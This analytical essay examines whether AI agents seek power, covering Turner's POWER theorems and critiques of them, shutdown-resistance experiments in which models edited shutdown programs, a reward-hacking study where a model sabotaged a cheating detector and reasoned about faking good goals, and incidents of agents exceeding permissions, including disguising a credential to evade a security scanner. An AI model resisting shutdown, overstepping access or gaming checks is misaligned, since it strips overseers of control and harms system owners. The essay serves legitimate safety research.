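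Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise take a credential because it is useful, without having any urge to gain access.

### Power as an average over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much. The optimal value V\*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect from state s. They define the POWER of a state as

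POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore how well an agent could do on average from a state if its goal were picked at random from that distribution. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

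Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one end state, where the agent stays for good. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can reach any of three end states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

The left end state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. An agent that cares almost entirely about the distant future will choose the path with the best end state. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent has a 3/4 chance of going right. A credential can work like the right path, because an agent that uses it may be able to choose among several outcomes, while an agent that stops at a block can only report the block.

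The advantage shrinks if the agent cares less about the future. Let A be the reward at the left end state, J the reward at the junction, and M the best of the three rewards beyond it. The left path is better when

A > (1 − γ) × J + γ × M

Since A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the right path is better equals the average of the right-hand side, which is 1/2 + γ/4.

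| Discount rate γ | Chance that the right path is better (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 72.5 |
| Close to 1 | 75 |

These percentages are shares of possible goals, so the 75% describes an observer's uncertainty about which goal the agent has. An agent with a known goal takes whichever path suits that goal.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require independent rewards. They apply to any reward function and cover every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of another state's options plus others, at least as many of these reassignments give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. In the example, a single reward of 1 could go on any of the four end states, and three of those four placements would favour the right path.

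Shutdown resembles the left path, because a switched-off agent stays in one state for good. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown if other end states are available. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, while dying leads only to the "game over" screen, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

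They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents like this would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their results cover agents that act optimally, and they acknowledge that even superhuman trained agents rarely do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two extensions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that a much wider class of decision-makers tends to seek power, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

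### From possible goals to actual agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking depends on the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Agents that exceed their permissions are some evidence for the second claim, but nothing they have done comes close to permanently disempowering humanity.

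He also argues that the theorems depend too much on how one counts states. Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

The two-path example has the same weakness. Suppose the left path had five end states that differed only in how the agent worded its report that it was blocked. If every end state had its own independent reward, the right path would hold the best outcome in only three of eight draws. But a sensible agent would value the five reports almost equally and would not change its choice, so the number of end states is not a good guide to what it would do.

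Thorstad objects more generally that reassigning an agent's rewards shows how agents with other goals would behave, not which goals training is likely to produce. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have had values that favoured robbing her, but that does not mean they were lucky not to have those values. In an earlier version of his argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he points out that the theorems assume very little about the people who design agents, although designers choose what to reward.

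This is a strong objection to treating goals as random. But designers' choices can also make matters worse. For example, a grader that checks only the result can reinforce overstepping on blocked tasks. That argument doesn't depend on counting possible goals.

I am less convinced by the reassurance Thorstad draws from a conversation with GPT-4o. He told the model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an agent can recognise an ethical problem and go ahead anyway, as the OpenAI agent that downloaded hospital data did.

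In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what it would probably choose. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and offer more choices later, but finds no general lean towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent must give up and the chance of failure, as well as the benefits. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first.

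Most tasks people give agents resemble the quart-of-milk example. An agent that has to restart a data job needs access to certain files, and gathering more would only slow it down. If Gallow is right, agents will probably take access when that is the quickest way to finish, but will not generally hoard it. Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

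Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But choosing between real options usually means giving something up, and then there may be no general answer to which option gives more power.

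One of his constructions shows why. It has four possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option Y lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected value each option offers to two kinds of agent.

| Agent's goals | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
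| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote the best. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't predict which option it will choose.

Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive to agents with almost any goal. It might predict relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Current coding agents are in the second situation, since a stolen credential may let an agent do more but also brings a risk that a monitor will stop the task.

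Turner was blunter about his own result, calling his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* "practically irrelevant to alignment" in a note he added to it in May 2023. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning. The theorem is about an agent that maximises a reward function. In training, however, reward only makes some behaviour more likely, and the resulting agent need not want reward or anything else that a simple function could describe.

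In the same note, he says his later work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically, so he did not give up on the whole line of research. But his correction means that researchers cannot work out a trained agent's goals by reading its reward function or by averaging over all reward functions, and have to look at what agents do.

### Did the agent misread its instructions?

The most innocent explanation is that an agent exceeds its permissions because it misunderstands which instruction matters most. In 2025, people disputed whether this kind of misunderstanding explained why some models resisted shutdown.

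Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. Some models changed the shutdown program so that they could continue. In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. In a later version with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, a model sabotaged the shutdown up to 97% of the time in some conditions.

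This looked like the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered another explanation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown did, even if it left problems unfinished, o3 and o4-mini complied every time.

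Palisade then tested clearer instructions, which reduced resistance, but some models, including xAI's Grok 4, continued to interfere. Models also resisted more when told that they would never run again. That result fits self-preservation better, although the warning could also make a model treat the exercise as a story about an AI fighting for its life.

Google DeepMind's result is strong evidence that ambiguity caused most of the resistance in the models it tested. But it doesn't explain why those models took the ambiguous instructions to mean they should finish the task. A person told both to finish a job and to let a colleague turn off the machine would probably let the colleague turn it off. A model trained mostly on completed tasks might finish the job instead, so training can cause such a misreading.

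In Unfinished-Bench, agents broke far fewer rules when the user stated them in the request than when they were in an internal document, but even then they broke some. Misunderstanding also can't explain why one agent disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, since the scanner had already refused it.

### Did it learn to get the reward for the task?

A second explanation is that training teaches agents to score well on the task at hand, and they take access when it helps with that. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, when discussing whether developers might accidentally train models to be deceptive. He thought this was possible, but said that reinforcement learning at the time ran over trajectories of a week at most, not a year. He therefore thought the natural prediction was that models would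 learn to "grab short-term reward" and would not develop the ambitious long-term goals that convergent power-seeking requires.

The reasoning is that training can reinforce only what improves the score before the trajectory ends. Access that would be useful only a year later earns no extra reward in a week-long trajectory, so training does not favour agents that collect it. In the two-path example, extra options similarly matter less to an agent that gives little weight to the future. But the discount rate is not the length of a trajectory, so the formula can't give a probability for a real agent.

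I think Shah's argument is sound as a default expectation, with two qualifications. First, a week is long enough for access to be useful more than once. An agent that finds an administrator's credential on the first day may be able to use it for every later step, so training could reward it for collecting access early and keeping it throughout the job. Second, Shah said that the limit held "for now". OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models may act for days or even weeks. Its training trajectories may be shorter than that, but developers who want agents to do week-long jobs have an obvious reason to lengthen them.

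An agent could also generalise beyond what training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having children who survived, and people came to care about many other things. Training on short tasks might similarly produce an agent with a longer-term goal that happened to help with short tasks. Shah's argument makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

This explanation predicts that agents will overstep mainly when doing so helps them finish, and the published incidents mostly fit. For example, the agent that spent a stranger's test tokens needed them for its task. The explanation also predicts that agents will hide an overstep if a grader might penalise it, because hiding it protects their score. Hiding is therefore poor evidence that an agent has plans beyond the task.

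### Is it acquiring a general taste for access?

The third explanation is more worrying: an agent that has repeatedly done well by crossing limits might come to value access in general, or become the kind of agent that ignores rules. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence that a narrow bad habit can spread to other behavior during training.

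The researchers began with a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a faulty program appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores on several other measures of misbehaviour rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in any other way.

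When the researchers asked the model to work on a project that included a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. In another test, they asked the model about its goals, and in about half of its responses it reasoned about pretending to have good ones. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

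When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the other misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from what the model learned about itself by cheating. If cheating is forbidden, a model that cheats may learn that it is a rule-breaker and go on to break other rules, but permission removes the basis for that conclusion.

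If exceeding permission works the same way, an agent that earns reward by using a credential it knows is off limits could learn something broader than how to finish blocked tasks. But the remedy would be harder to apply. There is little risk in telling a model that cheating is fine on a practice exercise, whereas telling it that it may use any credential it finds could teach it that it may do the same in a customer's system.

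The study has important limits as evidence about access. The researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. The model cheated on tests, and nobody measured whether it had begun to collect credentials or computing power. When it sabotaged a cheating detector, it also protected the habit it had just learned, which is a narrower aim than gaining power. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not consider their models dangerous, because the misbehaviour was easy to detect.

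Restraint carried over much less in Tu and Tu's small model, whose behaviour hardly changed on another benchmark. Breaking a rule that the model recognises may carry over more widely than a habit of choosing modest tools. The two experiments used very different models and measures, so this is only a tentative explanation.

### What happens when the task ends

The three explanations lead to different predictions, some of which researchers could test directly.

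| Situation | Agent misread its instructions | Agent learned to get the task's reward | Agent has a general taste for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states the limit clearly | Oversteps stop | Oversteps continue where they help | Oversteps continue, perhaps out of sight |
| An easy permitted route exists | Oversteps depend on how vague the request is | Agent has little reason to overstep | Agent takes extra access anyway |
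| The task ends | Agent has no further use for the access | Agent has no further use for the access | Agent tries to keep or widen the access |
| The next task is unrelated | Nothing carries over | Habit appears mainly on similar tasks | Habit appears on many kinds of task |

The best evidence on easy routes is mixed. Agents in AuthorizationBench often overstepped without needing to, which fits poorly with the second explanation, but vague requests and aimless exploration could explain much of that even if the agents don't value access for its own sake. In the rerun of ToolPrivBench, Qwen3-30B-A3B seldom used high privilege when the ordinary tools worked. A model that valued privilege for its own sake would presumably have used it anyway.

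There is very little evidence about what agents do with access after a task ends. Benchmarks usually stop when the agent submits its answer, and most incident reports focus on how the agent got in. Anthropic blocks its coding agent from setting up lasting access, which shows that the company takes the risk seriously but doesn't show how often agents try to do this.

The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining comes closest to the third explanation, because its tasks did not require it, but its developers did not show that the agent meant to use the money. The tips that other agents swapped on a wiki also outlasted a single task, but they could have helped agents score well on one task after another without any agent seeking power.

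A credential left on a machine may only mean that the agent failed to clean up, since many agents start each task with no memory of the last one. Better evidence of power-seeking would be an agent that hides the credential, renews it before it expires, or writes instructions so that a later agent can find it.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent temporary access for one task, telling it that the access must end with the task, and then assigning it something unrelated. They would record whether it removed the credential, left it alone or took steps to keep it. They could also tell some agents that more tasks would follow and others that this was the last. If agents kept more access only when they expected further work, they would be treating it as useful for goals they did not yet have, which is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. If they left it unused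 in both cases, Shah's explanation would be more plausible, at least for models trained on trajectories of similar length.
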